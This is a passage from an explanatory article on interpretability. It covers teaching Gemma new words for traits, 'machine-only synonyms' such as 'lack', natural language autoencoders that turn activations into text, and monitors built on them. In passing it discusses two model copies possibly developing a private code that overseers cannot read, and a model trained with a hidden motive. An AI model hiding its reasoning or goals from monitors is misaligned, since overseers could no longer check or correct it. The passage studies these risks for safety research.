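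The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant, although it had never seen a definition. They replaced the word in the request with Gemma's description and measured the effect again, a check they call *plug-in evaluation*. They did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

| Property | New word | Gemma's own definition | Gemma's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
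| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the difference between 92% and 83% comes from the word "like". Without that row, the definitions average 92% and the new words 90%, so for these properties a description in ordinary English works as well as a new word. This favours the objection.

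Short answers and flattering answers were concepts that already had shared words, since the researchers produced the training answers by asking a stronger language model for them in English. A harder case was answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones, a property that people have no everyday word for. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for it together with words for short answers and for answers containing numbers, and could then ask for various combinations of the three. Showing the model a few examples in the prompt generally failed to control this property.

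Freezing the model also limits what the new word can do, because its embedding is only an input to a network whose weights never change. Training can find an input that activates some combination of features the network already has, but it cannot add a feature the network lacks. So success with a new word is evidence that the model already had features it could use for the concept.

A stronger model wrote the chosen answers and the rejected ones represented Gemma's usual style, so the pairs may have unintended differences, as edited texts do. The result therefore isn't evidence that the contrast isolated the intended feature. The scores for single-sentence answers count sentences, so they would not show whether the new word had also become associated with the stronger model's style.

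### Asking for a "lack" answer

In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers, and one of them was, oddly, "lack". When they added a request for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma replied, "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

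The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4 with the same request. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, since machines treat them as equivalent and people don't. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the result doesn't show that other companies' models would respond the same way.

A colleague asked for "a lack answer" would probably be puzzled. They might connect the word with brevity afterwards, since a short answer lacks detail, but hardly anyone would predict that connection. A teacher who read Gemma's synonyms to check whether the lesson had worked might therefore take "lack" as a sign of failure, even though it produces roughly the right behaviour. The opposite mistake is more worrying. A teacher who looked only at the number of sentences would accept "lack" without knowing what it does in other requests.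 It might only shorten answers, or it might also make the model leave out warnings or reasons.

Gemma's definition of the word for wrong answers has a similar problem. It closed 127% of the gap, so answers given under the definition scored as more wrong than the training answers. But the version the researchers quote mentions truncated sentences, missing words and random characters, while the training answers were supposed to be incorrect, not garbled. A judge who rates only how wrong an answer is could give both kinds a high score. Garbled answers would be of little use to someone who wanted plausible misconceptions for a quiz.

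Plug-in evaluation therefore tests whether the model responds to two expressions in the same way. This is useful because a definition the model made up for the occasion would usually fail. But a person also has to read the definition, and the score doesn't depend on what that person understands by it.

### Translating activations into text

A definition of one word covers only a small part of what goes on inside a model. More recent tools try to describe its activations in general. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the original model and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards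 both for an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to know in advance what the activation represents.

Before this training, the two copies practised on summaries of texts, because the verbalizer wrote nonsense without it. After full training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The reward does not require the explanations to make sense to people. Two copies of the same model could in principle develop a private code, in which "lack" stood for brevity and the number of commas stood for something else. To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. It is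 weaker evidence against a code that relies on unusual associations between concepts, because those could survive translation.

Some explanations have led to discoveries. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned that language well before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a foreigner. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The model had learned from these examples to guess the user's native language from slight cues, which nobody had meant to teach it.

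The explanations are also often wrong in their details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Anyone can catch a false claim about a text by reading the text, but as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for independent evidence before fully trusting an explanation.

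Changing the explanation gives one kind of independent evidence. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers replaced rabbits with mice in the explanation. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added it strongly enough, the rhyme usually changed to "mouse" or "house", though the change succeeded only about half the time and some of the resulting lines were odd. The words in the explanation were evidently at least loosely connected to what the model did next.

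In a more demanding test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic reports that the investigator succeeded in under 3% of attempts without these explanations and in only 12% to 15% with them.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the concepts in a model's intermediate layers into words or word fragments, based on how small changes in the activations would affect later parts of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. It more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But existing words and word fragments can only approximate a concept that has no word. The paragraph-length explanations can describe such a concept more fully.

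Tools of this kind have become a priority for Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that the company now uses monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

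### Reading both halves of a pair

A teacher could use such a translator to inspect a contrast pair before training on it. Suppose the pair is a polite reply and a curt one with the same content. The teacher runs the model on both and translates the activations at corresponding points. If the explanations mention politeness for one reply and rudeness for the other, and otherwise match, the model probably has the feature and the pair probably isolates it. If they also differ on how expert the writer seems, the contrast is ambiguous, and the teacher can rewrite the replies. If they mention only expertise, the model may learn that from the pair instead of politeness.

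Errors in the explanations make this harder than it sounds. The verbalizer chooses its words partly at random, so two explanations of the same activation can differ. The teacher would need several explanations of each reply to find out which differences recur and which come from the verbalizer. Otherwise, invented details would look like differences between the replies.

Finding no difference is harder to interpret. The model may not represent the contrast, or the difference may lie in the 20% to 40% of the variance that the explanations don't capture, which could well include features people have no words for. The model might also represent the difference in another layer or at a different point in the text. A labelled probe could settle whether the activations contain the difference, if the teacher knows what to look for.

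Even a clear and accurate explanation describes the model only as it was before the lesson. It can show that the model has a feature for politeness, but training may still reinforce some other difference between the replies.

A more direct test would have people read the model's description of a concept, use it to sort new answers, and compare their sorting with the model's. The grandmasters took this kind of test when they chose moves in positions they had not seen before. People given only the word "lack" would presumably do badly, even though the word works well enough on Gemma.
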